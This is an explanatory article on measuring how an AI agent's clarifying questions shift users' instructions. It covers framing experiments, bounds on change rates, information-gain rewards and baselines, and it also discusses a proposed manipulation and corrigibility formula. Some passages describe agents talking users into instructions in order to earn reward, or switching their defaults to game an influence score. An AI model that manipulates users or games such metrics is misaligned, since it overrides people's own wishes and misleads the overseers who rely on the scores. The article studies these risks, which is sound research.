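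These numbers are not a reliable guide to the size of such effects. *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?* reports that the difference between "smashed" and "hit" has been difficult to replicate. The paper describes two newer experiments, with 1,204 participants, that test whether the difference depends on people describing the accident in their own words and on what they infer from the wording. Inferring something from the verb is reasonable, because someone who asks about cars "smashing" into each other seems to know that the crash was severe. The verb may therefore convey a fact, or an apparent fact, as well as frame the question.

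A clarifying question asks what a person wants rather than what they saw, but people often rely on memory to decide what they want. Asking "What should I do with the abandoned drafts?" could lead someone to believe that nobody has used the drafts lately. If so, the wording could influence later instructions about the folder, including ones the agent never asked for. Researchers testing wording should therefore ask people afterward both what they want done with the files and what they believe about them.

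### When the questioner is a chatbot

Chan and colleagues (2024) tested leading questions from a chatbot in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*. Their 200 participants watched a video of a robbery. Some then took a survey that included misleading questions. Others answered the questions in conversation with a scripted chatbot or one built on a large language model. People who talked to the language model formed more than three times as many false memories as a control group and 1.7 times as many as people who took the survey.

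The survey contained the same misleading questions, so their wording can't explain why the language model did worse. Unlike the survey, the model also replied to people's answers and confirmed their mistakes. These figures come from 2024 models, so they can't predict what a current agent would do, but agents still reply to answers. If an agent responds to "delete" with "Good idea, that will keep things clean" and to "archive" with "OK", its replies could influence what people say next even if the question was balanced. Researchers who want to measure the effect of the question alone also have to keep the replies the same.

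In Siro, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues (2025), *Do Images Clarify?*, 73 people saw clarifying questions with and without an image. The researchers told participants what to look for, such as information about A-line wedding dresses, so the images could affect only how people expressed what they wanted. People strongly preferred having images when they answered the questions, but their answers to the text-only questions led to better search results because they put more into words when they had no image to rely on. When people instead rewrote their original search query after seeing the question, images led to more precise queries and better results.

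An image might have more effect on people who are looking for a dress of their own. A picture of one style makes that style prominent, much as a suggestion does, but it also shows people what the style looks like, so it isn't purely a frame. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, cite earlier research on an app for skin conditions, whose users tended to anchor on its example images. In their own main experiment, 130 people brought real health questions to two chatbots and rated the one that actively asked for context as more helpful. The experiment compared two styles of conversation by people's ratings, so it can't show whether anyone's request changed, but it does show that researchers can recruit people who have a need of their own.

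Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, come closer to testing small changes of wording. They argue that many of the human ratings that developers use to train language models don't reflect genuine preferences. In their survey, 15 people used a 100-point scale to rate how harmful it would be to answer certain requests. One pair of requests was about taking apart an app to find its weaknesses, with the person doing it described as "a security researcher" in one version and as someone "studying penetration testing" in the other. Across two such pairs, the average rating shifted by 17.7 points, but the shift was statistically significant for only one pair.

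The survey is weak evidence about clarifying questions. Ghafouri and colleagues state that they didn't design it as a controlled experiment, and they reworded what people judged rather than the question people were asked. The closest parallel would be an agent that describes the same option as either "clearing out" the drafts or "erasing" them. The figures are also hard to reconcile. Only about 13% of the participants, or two people, changed a rating by 15 points or more. For the averages to shift by 17.7 points, those two would have had to move across most of the scale, or most of the others would have had to shift by nearly 15 points in the same direction.

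The paper's analysis of an existing dataset is more informative. In that dataset, 90 people had rated both versions of the security request, and 22% of them had rated the two versions more than 30 points apart. Their shifts went in both directions and nearly canceled out, so the average ratings were close, at 48.2 and 49.3. A comparison of separate groups would have missed these shifts.

But the wording may not account for all 22%, because people also rate identical things differently on different occasions. One person in another dataset gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 points. As in a before-and-after study, a control group is needed to show how many answers would have changed anyway. Here, that group would get the identical question twice.

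### Slanting the question on purpose

Researchers can only compare the wordings they think of, and an agent's ordinary question may have a slant that nobody has noticed. There may be no perfectly neutral wording to compare it with. Economists face a similar problem, called a demand effect, in which participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and act accordingly. It's difficult to remove every hint of what the researchers hope for, so de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, add obvious hints in both directions and measure how much participants' behavior changes.

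In one of their tasks, people decide how much money to share with someone else. Some read that the researchers expect participants to give more than they normally would, and others read that the researchers expect them to give less. In a stronger version, people read that they "will do us a favor" by giving more, or less.

Let $a$ be what people would do without any hint, and $a^L$ what they do in the ordinary experiment, with whatever hidden hints it contains. Let $a^-$ and $a^+$ be what they do after a deliberate hint to go lower or higher. The method assumes that

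$$a^- \le a^L \le a^+ \qquad \text{and} \qquad a^- \le a \le a^+$$

The left-hand condition holds if people go along with hints instead of defying them. The right-hand condition also requires the deliberate hints to be at least as strong as the hidden ones. If both conditions hold, the unknown $a$ lies between $a^-$ and $a^+$, which researchers can observe, and the hidden hints can't have moved people by more than $a^+ - a^-$.

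In experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks, responses to the weak hints differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations depending on the hint's direction, and responses to the strong ones by 0.6. For a yes-or-no choice that splits people about 40 to 60, these gaps would be roughly 6 and 29 percentage points. The conversion is only a rough guide for AI agents, because these hints came from researchers and mostly concerned games with money.

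Researchers can use the method in its original form to check experiments on clarifying questions. Participants who see "Delete" ticked may guess that the researchers want them to accept it. Suppose weak hints from the researchers move the share who delete by three points in either direction, so that it ranges from 37% to 43% with "Delete" ticked and from 21% to 27% with "Archive" ticked. The effect of the tick would then be between 37 − 27 = 10 points and 43 − 21 = 22 points. Demand effects could have somewhat inflated the 16 points from the factorial design, but they couldn't account for all of them.

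The same method can be applied to the agent by having it give the hints. In the invented figures from the start, 30% of people had the drafts deleted after an open question, 41% after a suggestion to delete and 22% after a suggestion to archive. If both conditions hold, the share who would choose deletion without any slant is between 22% and 41%. The open question's hidden slant, whatever caused it, therefore raised deletion by at most eight percentage points or lowered it by at most 11.

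It is uncertain whether the method's conditions hold for an agent. A hint must change what people believe the other side wants without changing what they want themselves. "I suggest deleting the old drafts" probably fails this test, because people may take it as advice. "It would make my job easier if you chose deletion" comes closer, since it gives people a reason to oblige the agent but no evidence that deletion is better for them. However, it might irritate some people into doing the opposite. De Quidt and colleagues found that participants mostly complied with hints, and the method still works if a few don't, but people may not be as willing to oblige a program that says a choice would make its job easier.

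If the hints are weaker than the slant in the ordinary question, the true share may lie outside the interval, but if they are very strong, the interval may be too wide to be useful. A sensible study would probably use both weak and strong hints, as de Quidt and colleagues did.

Like any comparison of frames, the interval misses influence that every version shares, such as the effect of a list that leaves out the option of keeping the drafts in place. In Schuman and Scott's study, 2.4% of respondents named one of the four listed problems when they weren't shown the list. Even if interviewers had shown everyone the list and hinted strongly for and against those problems, the interval might not have reached down to 2.4%.

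## What numbers express the size of the shift?

The size of a shift depends on whether researchers measure the average shift, which is the change in the group as a whole, or the change rate, which is the share of people who would have given a different instruction in the other arm. Comparing two separate groups measures the average shift directly but gives only upper and lower limits on the change rate, and those limits can be very far apart.

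### Two possible instructions per person

Statisticians describe the problem in terms of potential outcomes. Each person has one instruction they would give in each arm, and an experiment shows only the one for the arm they were in. With two suggestions and two possible treatments of the old drafts, there are four kinds of people:

| | If the agent suggests deletion | If the agent suggests archiving |
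|---|---|---|
| Deletes either way | Delete | Delete |
| Follows the suggestion | Delete | Archive |
| Defies the suggestion | Archive | Delete |
| Archives either way | Archive | Archive |

Someone who says "delete" after a suggestion to delete could be in either of the first two rows. The share of people who accept a suggestion is therefore a poor measure of its influence, because some of them would have said the same thing anyway.

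Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, test whether a user's suggested answer influenced a language model's answer. If the model gives the suggested answer, they run it four more times without the suggestion. They count the suggestion as influential if the same answer comes up at most once in those four runs, and as not influential if it comes up at least three times. They don't score cases where it comes up twice. Researchers can't reset a person like this, so they have to compare groups or ask the same person again later.

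### Shifts in a group's answers

Suppose an experiment with three equal arms produced these invented figures, which replace the earlier ones:

| What the agent does | Delete | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests archiving | 40% | 60% |
| Asks openly | 50% | 50% |
| Suggests deletion | 65% | 35% |

The average shift between the two suggestions is 65 − 40 = 25 percentage points. Calculating it doesn't require seeing both of a person's potential answers, because the average of the individual differences equals the difference between the two averages.

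Comparing each suggestion with the open question splits the 25-point shift into two effects. Suggesting deletion moved people 15 points toward deletion, and suggesting archiving moved them 10 points toward archiving. This treats the open question as the baseline, a choice that needs justification. By the sample-size standards used earlier, detecting the 15-point and 10-point effects takes about 170 and 380 people per arm, compared with about 60 for the full shift.

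The average shift works less well when people can give more than two answers. Suppose the agent suggests archiving to one group and leaving the drafts in place to another. In both groups 30% delete, but archiving falls from 55% to 35% and leaving the drafts in place rises from 15% to 35%. Anyone who tracked only deletion would find no shift at all. Total variation distance covers all the answers at once:

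$$d(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |P(a) - Q(a)|$$

Here $P(a)$ and $Q(a)$ are the shares of the two groups that give answer $a$. In this example the distance is ½(0 + 0.20 + 0.20) = 0.20. For the suggestions to delete and to archive, it is ½(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. When there are only two answers, the distance always equals the average shift.

The distance reflects how well someone could guess, from a person's answer alone, which of the two suggestions the agent made. They would be right half the time without the answer and, using the best strategy, 62.5% of the time with it, which is a half plus half the distance. The distance ignores the direction of the shift and is never negative, so chance differences can't cancel out. Two groups of 100 people with identical wishes, split evenly between deleting and archiving, would still show a distance of about 0.06 on average.

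A third measure is the mutual information between frame and answer, which is how much knowing the agent's wording reduces uncertainty about what the person will say. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a choice that a share $p$ of people make, it is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is one bit for an even split and zero when everyone answers alike. If half the people get each suggestion, 52.5% of them delete overall, and $H(0.525)$ is 0.9982 bits. Among those who got the suggestion to delete it is $H(0.65)$, or 0.9341 bits, and among the others it is $H(0.40)$, or 0.9710 bits. These average 0.9525, so knowing the suggestion removes about 0.046 bits of uncertainty.

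Mutual information makes a substantial shift look tiny. Its maximum here is one bit, which would mean that the suggestion completely determined the answer. A shift of 25 percentage points is a quarter of the largest possible shift but gives less than 5% of the largest possible mutual information. Halving a shift cuts the information to roughly a quarter. For two suggestions and two answers, the 25 points are easier to understand. Mutual information is more useful for comparing many wordings and many answers at once, because no single difference in percentages can summarize them.

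Mutual information also depends on how often the agent uses each frame. If 95% of people got the suggestion to delete, mutual information would fall to about 0.009 bits, even though each suggestion would affect people exactly as before. *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2019), a study of how two neural networks influence each other through messages, illustrates this problem with a speaker that almost always sends the same message and a listener that repeats whatever it receives. The speaker controls the listener completely, but the mutual information between their messages is close to zero.

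They therefore feed the listener messages drawn evenly from all the possibilities, including ones the speaker would hardly ever send, and compare its response to the actual message with its average response to these. An experiment on clarifying questions also samples evenly if its arms are equal in size. The records of an agent that nearly always suggests deletion are not an even sample, so a low score calculated from them would be poor evidence of how strongly the suggestion affects people's instructions.

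### How many people would answer differently

A shift of 25 points doesn't mean that 25% of people changed their answer. Suppose a share $x$ of people defy the agent's suggestion. Those who follow it must then outnumber them by 25 points, or the averages wouldn't come out right. The followers are $x + 0.25$, and the change rate is

$$x + (x + 0.25) = 0.25 + 2x$$

Everyone who defies the agent deletes when it suggests archiving, so $x$ can't be more than 40%. They also archive when it suggests deletion, so $x$ can't be more than 35% either. The change rate therefore lies between 25% and 95%. Both extremes fit the data perfectly:

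| | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete either way | 40% | 5% |
| Follow the suggestion | 25% | 60% |
| Defy the suggestion | 0% | 35% |
| Archive either way | 35% | 0% |
| **Change rate** | **25%** | **95%** |

In general, if shares $p$ and $q$ of the two groups ask for deletion, the change rate $C$ satisfies

$$|p - q| \le C \le \min(p + q,\; 2 - p - q)$$

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) gives the limits for changes in one direction. For the folder, the followers are between 25% and 60% and the defiers between 0% and 35%. The two groups are smallest together and largest together, so adding the two lower limits, and then the two upper limits, gives the limits on the change rate. A larger experiment of the same kind can't narrow this range. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) and *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) show that such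 limits are sharp, meaning that each one is reached in some possible population.

The range is widest when the averages don't move at all. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a website test in which half the users shown each version click. The new version may have affected nobody, or it may have made every user who would have clicked stop clicking and every other user start. Likewise, if 50% of people delete the drafts after either suggestion, the change rate could be anything from zero to 100%. The harm-rating data from Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that averages can hide changes like this in practice, because large shifts in both directions nearly canceled out.

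Researchers can narrow the range by assuming that nobody defies the agent. Tian and Pearl call this kind of assumption monotonicity, and under it the change rate equals the average shift, 25%. The assumption may be nearly true of a polite suggestion, since participants in the experiments by de Quidt and colleagues mostly went along with hints. But even a few defiers would raise the change rate noticeably, because an extra follower has to offset each one. If 5% of people defied the agent, the change rate would be 35%.

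It's safer to use what researchers know about the participants. Suppose half of them said in an earlier questionnaire that they usually keep old files, and the other half said that they usually clear them out. With invented figures, the groups might respond like this:

| | Delete if archiving suggested | Delete if deletion suggested | Change rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually keep files | 10% | 40% | 30% to 50% |
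| Usually clear them out | 70% | 90% | 20% to 40% |
| Everyone | 40% | 65% | 25% to 45% |

The overall percentages are the same as before, but the upper limit has dropped from 95% to 45% because few offsetting changes can be hidden among people who nearly always keep their files. The lower limit can also rise if the groups move in opposite directions. If one group went from 30% to 70% and the other from 70% to 30%, the average shift would be zero, but at least 40% of people would have changed. Splitting people into groups still won't usually produce an exact figure. Kallus proves that the share of people moved in one direction can be determined exactly only if, among people who look alike to the researchers, everyone gives the same answer in at least one of the arms.

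The same data also apply to individual cases. Suppose a person's drafts are gone, the agent had suggested deleting them, and the person wants to know whether the suggestion was to blame. Tian and Pearl define the probability of necessity, which here is the chance that someone who asked for deletion after that suggestion would have archived after the other one. Dividing the limits on followers by the 65% who asked for deletion puts this probability between 38% and 92%. Because the lower limit is below 50%, the experiment can't establish that the suggestion more likely than not made the difference. It could if deletion were more than twice as common after the suggestion to delete as after the other one. Tian and Pearl say courts have often used this threshold when deciding legal responsibility.

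### Answers that change by themselves

Researchers can observe the change rate more directly by asking each person about the drafts twice, with a different suggestion each time. But some people change their answer even when the agent repeats the same question. The share who do this is the noise floor.

Suppose 30% of people change their answer between two differently worded suggestions, compared with 10% in a control group that gets the same suggestion both times. The change rate is 20 points above the noise floor, and the different wording probably caused the excess. Detecting a gap this large takes about 60 people per group.

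The excess is not quite the same as the share of people whom the wording would move. Someone who follows both suggestions may also slip on one occasion, so that their two answers match by accident. If slips are equally likely for everyone and unrelated to the wording, a share $t$ of people moved by the wording would produce a change rate of

$$0.9t + 0.1(1 - t) = 0.1 + 0.8t$$

Setting this equal to 30% gives $t$ = 25%, so simple subtraction slightly understates the effect. But the correction's assumption may be false, because the people most easily swayed by a suggestion may also be the most likely to change their instructions without one. Reporting both rates and their difference lets readers judge for themselves.

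The noise floor depends heavily on the decision. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had people choose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The larger of their two studies included 52 people who answered enough questions over up to ten sessions in two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session. People departed from their own usual choice at most 1% of the time on the three easy pairs, but 12% to 14% of the time on the three controversial ones.

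The noise floor for the controversial pairs would be higher than that, because it comes from comparing two answers with each other rather than each answer with the person's usual one. If a person gives their less usual answer a fraction $m$ of the time, two of their answers will differ with probability $2m(1-m)$. With the differences between people that Boerstler and colleagues report, two answers from the same person would disagree roughly a fifth of the time.

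Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. People took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For one pair, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. People were also less consistent when the two patients were nearly equal on the things they seemed to care about. A noise floor measured on an easy decision would therefore be far too low for a hard one, so an experiment on old drafts needs to measure its own noise floor.

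Choices about the work of AI systems can be noisier still. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of AI responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Ten of them judged 75 pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, and some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other response. Still, if an experiment on such choices found that 30% of people answered differently after a change of wording, noise alone could explain the result.

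### Memory and order in repeated questions

A person who remembers their first answer may repeat it. This lowers both the noise floor and the change rate, and it probably lowers the change rate more if the person wants to seem consistent. To make repeats hard to recognize, Boerstler and colleagues mixed the six pairs in with dozens of others, swapped the patients between left and right, and listed their characteristics in different orders. But the order of the options is part of the framing, so some of the instability they measured may have come from the reshuffling. A strict noise floor would require the same order each time.

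The repetition is harder to disguise with a single folder. If an agent suggests deleting the drafts on Monday and archiving them on Thursday, it may seem to have found a reason to change its mind, and people could reasonably change theirs too. A longer gap helps them forget the first suggestion but leaves more time for their wishes to change. The control group should therefore wait just as long between its two identical questions, so that ordinary changes of mind affect both groups equally.

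To account for order, researchers can give half the people the suggestion to delete first and the other half the suggestion to archive first. They can then analyze the first answers as an experiment with two separate groups, since no earlier question has influenced those answers. If the two suggestions produce a gap of 25 points among first answers but only 10 among second answers, people are probably sticking to what they said before. The change rate from the repeated questions will then be too low, and researchers can trust only the limits calculated from the first answers.

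Carrying out the instruction also prevents the agent from asking the second question about the same folder, because the drafts have already been deleted. The agent has to either wait until both answers are in or ask about a similar folder the second time. If it uses a similar folder, the control group also needs two similar folders. Otherwise the researchers would mistake differences between the folders for effects of the wording.

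### Turning free text into something countable

All these measures need answers that researchers can sort into categories, but people give agents free-form instructions like "bin whatever's from before March, but check with me about the interview notes". Coders who don't know which arm of the study the person was in can break each instruction into decisions from a list fixed in advance, such as whether to delete the drafts, which ones to delete, and whether to ask first.

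Two coders working separately can show how reliable the sorting is, but their raw rate of agreement can be misleading. If 90% of instructions are to archive, two coders who guessed at random in those proportions would still agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here, 94% agreement would give a kappa of (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. If coders misread 5% of instructions in each direction, their errors will also make a true shift of 25 points look like 22.5, and will usually make the change rate between two answers from the same person look too high.

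A language model can do some of the sorting. Zhou and colleagues used one to decide whether two free-text answers matched, and its decisions agreed strongly with two human annotators'. The answers were mostly to factual questions, so a model that judges instructions would need to be checked separately against human judgments.

Another method is to give each instruction to the same agent, let it work on a copy of the folder, and compare the results. "Bin them" and "get rid of these" then count as the same instruction if both end in deletion. Researchers can also measure how much a difference matters, for example by counting the files that survive in one copy but not the other. However, the agent's misreadings and default choices also affect the result. The agent may also treat the same instruction differently on different runs, so this method needs a separate noise floor for the agent.

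The easiest method is embedding distance. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar lists tend to be about similar things. Researchers could use these lists to compute how far apart the instructions from two arms are without reading them. But the distance reflects wording as well as substance. It could be small between "Delete the old drafts" and "don't delete the old drafts", which share nearly all their words but have opposite consequences. A clarifying question also gives people new words to repeat, so an agent that mentions archiving could increase the distance between two arms even if everyone wants the same thing.

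Ghafouri and colleagues used embeddings to find requests similar enough to compare, and seven pairs scored above their cutoff. When they examined the content, only three pairs meant the same thing. In the other four, one request was meaningfully more harmful than the other. Embeddings may help researchers find instructions worth reading closely, but the distance between two embeddings doesn't by itself show that anyone asked for something different.

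### Information gain

Developers who score clarifying questions usually want to know how much an agent learns from them. A common score is expected information gain, which Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, write in this form:

$$I(G; A \mid Q, x) = \mathbb{E}_{A}\left[H(G \mid x) - H(G \mid x, Q, A)\right]$$

Here $G$ is the user's goal, $x$ the conversation so far, $Q$ the question and $A$ the answer. The score is the uncertainty about the goal before the question minus the uncertainty expected after the answer. If the agent assigns equal probability to deletion and archiving and treats the user's answer as accurate, asking about the drafts gains one bit of information.

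The agent gains one bit whether it asks openly, suggests deletion or suggests archiving, because in each case it starts out unsure and ends up certain. The 25-point difference between the suggestions doesn't affect this score, and neither does whether the question brought out an intent the person already had or gave them a new one.

Calculating the expected gain over every possible goal and answer is impractical, so Deng and colleagues train their model with a substitute. They reward each question by how much the exchange raises the probability that the model assigns to the user's true goal:

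$$R = \frac{1}{L}\left[\log P(G^* \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G^* \mid x)\right]$$

$G^*$ is the text of the true goal, and $L$ is its length. The goal comes from a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and a language model given this goal plays the user. The method improved the success rate by 3.7% over agents that asked no questions. The goal is fixed in advance, as in the work of Pranav M R and colleagues, so training neither rewards nor punishes steering.

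The result could be different with real people, whose goals nobody has written down beforehand. Suppose developers used the person's final instruction as the true goal. If an agent thought deletion was only 20% likely and then got the person to ask for it, the probability would rise from 0.2 to 1, a gain of about 2.3 bits before dividing by length. Confirming the expected wish to archive would gain only 0.3 bits. The agent would get the most reward when people gave unexpected instructions, and the reward would be the same whether it had discovered what they wanted or talked them into it.

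Information gain can penalize steering if the agent has an accurate model of how people respond to suggestions. Suppose half the people have a settled wish to delete and half to archive, and a suggestion to delete gets 30% of the second group to say "delete" anyway, which produces the 65% in the example. An agent that accounted for this would treat "delete" as unreliable evidence of what the person wants, and the question would gain only about 0.49 bits instead of one. This works only if people's goals stay the same while their answers change. If the suggestion changes the goal itself, the new answer is accurate, and information gain doesn't penalize the steering.

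Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, also criticize information gain, but for ignoring what the agent will do with the answer. A question can therefore score highly without being relevant to the task. Asking whether someone likes blue or green folder icons also gains one bit, but the answer has no bearing on the drafts. Their agent instead scores a question by how much the answer should improve the result, minus a penalty for asking, similar to the formula from Pranav M R and colleagues. On a benchmark of household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of people's simulated preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions.

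Their approach handles irrelevant questions but not steering, because it too treats the person's intent as fixed. A developer who wants to catch both problems needs a second score alongside either of these. Information gain is the mutual information between goal and answer, and it should be high. The second score is the mutual information between frame and answer, which should be close to zero. An experiment can estimate this score without knowing anyone's goal, since the researchers chose the frames and can read the answers.

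## What should the agent's influence be compared against?

No baseline suits every purpose, and the same question can look harmless or pushy depending on the baseline. To find out whether an agent steers people, it usually makes most sense to compare its question with another way of asking that gives the same facts. Even an agent that asks nothing, which may seem a more natural baseline, affects the result through whatever it does with the old drafts.

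### One suggestion, five scores

In the invented figures from the start, 41% of people had the drafts deleted after the agent wrote "I suggest deleting the old drafts". How much of that is the agent's doing depends on what it would have done instead. The table adds three more baselines, also with invented figures:

| What the agent does instead | People who have the drafts deleted | Influence of the suggestion |
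|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing and deletes the drafts | 40% | +1 point |
| Asks nothing and archives the drafts | 26% | +15 points |
| Asks openly | 30% | +11 points |
| States the same facts and waits | 34% | +7 points |
| Does what a typical helper would do | 44% | −3 points |

The suggestion is identical in every row, yet its score runs from 15 points toward deletion to 3 points away from it.

The two silent agents differ only in what they guess. Suppose 30% of people want the drafts deleted, the rest want them archived, and six in seven people object when the agent guesses wrong. If the agent deletes by default, 40% of people end up having the drafts deleted, made up of the 30% who wanted that and another 10% who didn't object. If it archives by default, the figure is 26%, even though people want the same things in both cases. The ten-point gap between silence and the open question could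 therefore come entirely from people who didn't correct a wrong guess, although it looked like a sign that asking had made people think again.

Probably fewer than six in seven people would object to a wrong guess. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who got no questions named the planted fault in 38% of the faulty answers. If half of people objected, the silent agents would end up at 65% and 15%. The same suggestion would then score either 24 points toward archiving or 26 points toward deletion, depending on which silent agent it was compared against.

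Pranav M R and colleagues measured how well an assistant guesses when it can't ask questions. The assistant had to write a full description of an image from a request that left out some of the details. It recovered 14.8% of the missing details without asking and 27.7% when it asked one question about each. Training raised the result with questions to 78.2%. Without questions, the assistant left out or got wrong most of the missing details, and any image made from its description has to show something in those places. Two trained versions recovered 13.6% and 18.2% without asking. An agent's influence score could therefore change between versions because its silent guesses changed, even if it asked the same questions.

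Leaving the drafts where they are is also a guess, since the person asked for a tidy folder. Researchers who want a baseline in which the agent doesn't ask can run one arm for each default and report them all, or use the real product's default. The product's default is the right choice for a developer deciding whether the agent should ask at all, because it is what people would get if the agent didn't ask.

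One baseline is an agent that states the facts and waits, for example by writing "There are forty old drafts here, which I can delete or archive". This baseline is most useful when the agent's clarification also gives the person information. Suppose 15% of people delete after reading "I suggest archiving, since deletion is permanent", compared with 40% when the agent says nothing and 18% when it says only that deletion is permanent. Compared with silence, the clarification reduces deletions by 25 points, but the suggestion accounts for only three of them. However, the agent may select facts that favor one choice. If both messages mention the two gigabytes the drafts take up but not the interview notes in them, the comparison won't detect the effect of that selection.

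Comparing the agent with a typical assistant or a human helper shows whether it influences people more than they are used to. In the table, the typical helper often says something like "Shall I bin these?", so the agent's suggestion seems mild. But if helpers commonly push deletion, this baseline makes every agent that does so look normal. As more people delegate such chores to AI agents, those agents become the typical helpers. Human helpers would be a steadier but more expensive baseline.

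### An earlier version of the problem

Researchers faced the same choice with recommender systems, the programs that decide which posts or videos people see next. What people see can change what they like, so a recommender can satisfy people's preferences partly by changing them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) proposed estimating these shifts before a recommender goes live. The method learns how preferences respond to recommendations, compares the predicted shifts with shifts that the researchers define as safe, and penalizes the recommender for departing from the safe ones.

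They used two baselines: the preferences people start with, and those they would have after random recommendations. In simulations, recommenders trained with the penalty stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts. The method's estimates also ranked the recommenders in the same order as the simulated users' true preferences did. Researchers can't observe real users' true preferences, so with real users they can check only how well the method predicts behavior.

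Comparing people with their starting preferences counts everything they learn as a shift. The random baseline seems more promising for clarifying questions. If the agent tossed a coin between suggesting deletion and suggesting archiving, the baseline would be 31.5%, the average of 41% and 22%, and the suggestion to delete would score 9.5 points. Researchers wouldn't need to find a neutral wording or decide what a silent agent should do. But each person would still be pushed in one direction, and the baseline would depend on which suggestions were included. Adding "I suggest leaving the drafts in place", for example, would change it.

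### Comparison with an agent that does nothing

In 2024, Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a measure of manipulation as part of an attempt to define corrigibility mathematically. Its baseline is an agent that takes no action:

$$\text{manipulation}(\pi) = \frac{1 + \max(0,\, -\text{empowerment}(\pi))}{\text{sim}\big(P(V \mid \pi),\, P(V \mid \pi_0)\big)} - 1$$

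Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, the rule it acts by, and $\pi_0$ is the policy of doing nothing. $V$ stands for the values of the person the agent serves, and $P(V \mid \pi)$ is the probability of each possible set of values if the agent follows $\pi$. The similarity, sim, is 1 if the two distributions are identical and falls toward 0 as they move apart. Empowerment is how much more power the person has than they would have if the agent did nothing.

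In this scheme, power is the extent to which people's actions turn their values into results. Suppose an agent works out from someone's diary that they want the drafts archived, and archives them no matter what the person types. The person gets what they want but has no power over the drafts. An agent scores zero for manipulation if it leaves people's values as they would have been and doesn't reduce their power.

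Harms suggests measuring the similarity as $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Suppose people's answers reflect their values, 40% would want deletion if the agent did nothing, and nobody loses power. With the invented figures, the open question scores about 0.022 for manipulation and the suggestion to delete scores about 0.0002. The agent that pushes deletion seems a hundred times less manipulative than the one that only asks the open question, because its push happens to bring people back to the baseline.

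Harms said this comparison may be too simple, because it discourages an agent from helping people change in ways they would endorse on reflection, even by talking about the history of philosophy. Reminding someone about the interview notes would also count against the agent.

A reader of the proposal objected that the agent also couldn't protect people from manipulation by others. For example, a storage company's pop-up might persuade people that old drafts slow down their computer. If the agent did nothing, they would come to want the drafts deleted. Blocking the pop-up makes their wishes differ from that baseline, so the formula counts the protection as manipulation. Harms agreed and added that the agent couldn't even give people tools to protect themselves. In the extreme case, it might manipulate people on behalf of whoever would otherwise have done it, here by blocking the pop-up and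 then arguing for deletion itself.

Harms was also asked why the agent wouldn't influence what people ask for while leaving their values alone, and replied that this would take away their power. If an agent forces everyone to order pizza whatever they want to eat, their orders no longer express their values, and their power is zero. This answer works for total control but less well for ordinary steering. An agent that tidies a folder well gives people much more power than one that does nothing, so empowerment can stay positive even if a suggestion gets some people to say "delete" against their own wishes. Their values haven't changed either, so the formula gives a manipulation score of zero.

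Harms warned from the outset that the formalism was certainly wrong, and in 2025 advised discarding it. The flaw was in its definition of power, which subtracts one expected value from another. The subtracted term was supposed to define what it means to have no power. But an agent that maximizes the difference has a reason to make that term as low as possible, and it could do so by ruining the world for people whose actions match their values. The wider idea of agents whose only goal is corrigibility remains untested. In an interview recorded in October 2025, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed.

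A similar problem arises whenever an agent can affect its own baseline. Suppose developers compare an agent's suggestions with what it does by default when it stays silent. The agent can reduce the score of its suggestion to delete from 15 points to one by switching that default from archiving to deletion. Researchers should therefore set the default themselves before they see any results.

### One moment at a time

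Harms answered the objection about protection by limiting the comparison to a single moment. In this version, the agent has a tiny chance each minute, say one in $10^{30}$, of doing nothing for that minute. The baseline is what the person would value if the agent did nothing this minute, which is roughly what they value already. The agent could protect the person from outside influence on request. Over the years, the person's values might end up far from those of someone whose agent never acted, but they would change little from one minute to the next.

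Using a one-minute freeze also removes an odd consequence of the original baseline, in which the agent never does anything. People would soon switch off such an agent and build another. If the new agent would have changed their values, the formula would push the real agent to change them in the same way. People wouldn't replace an agent because it froze for a minute.

The short comparison suits a clarifying question because it compares what people want after the question with what they wanted just before. But it seems likely to miss slow changes, because each new baseline includes the influence of all the earlier questions. If an agent moves people one point toward deletion with every folder it tidies, 20 folders could add up to 20 points, though no single comparison would show more than one. Harms considered adding a penalty that also covers past and future moments, but didn't work out the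 details.

Another reader suggested giving each instruction an expected amount of influence. Someone who says "Teach me about philosophy" is inviting the agent to change their mind, so the agent shouldn't try to prevent that. But it also shouldn't push its own views through subtly chosen explanations. Among the ordinary ways of carrying out the request, it would avoid those with an unusually large influence on what the person values. If it wasn't sure how much influence the person wanted, it could ask.

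Limiting the amount of influence isn't enough, as noted in one reply. A propagandist might offer resources to any agent that instills certain values in its users, and an agent could accept and use all its permitted influence to instill them. The influence must also be of a kind people would expect from the request.

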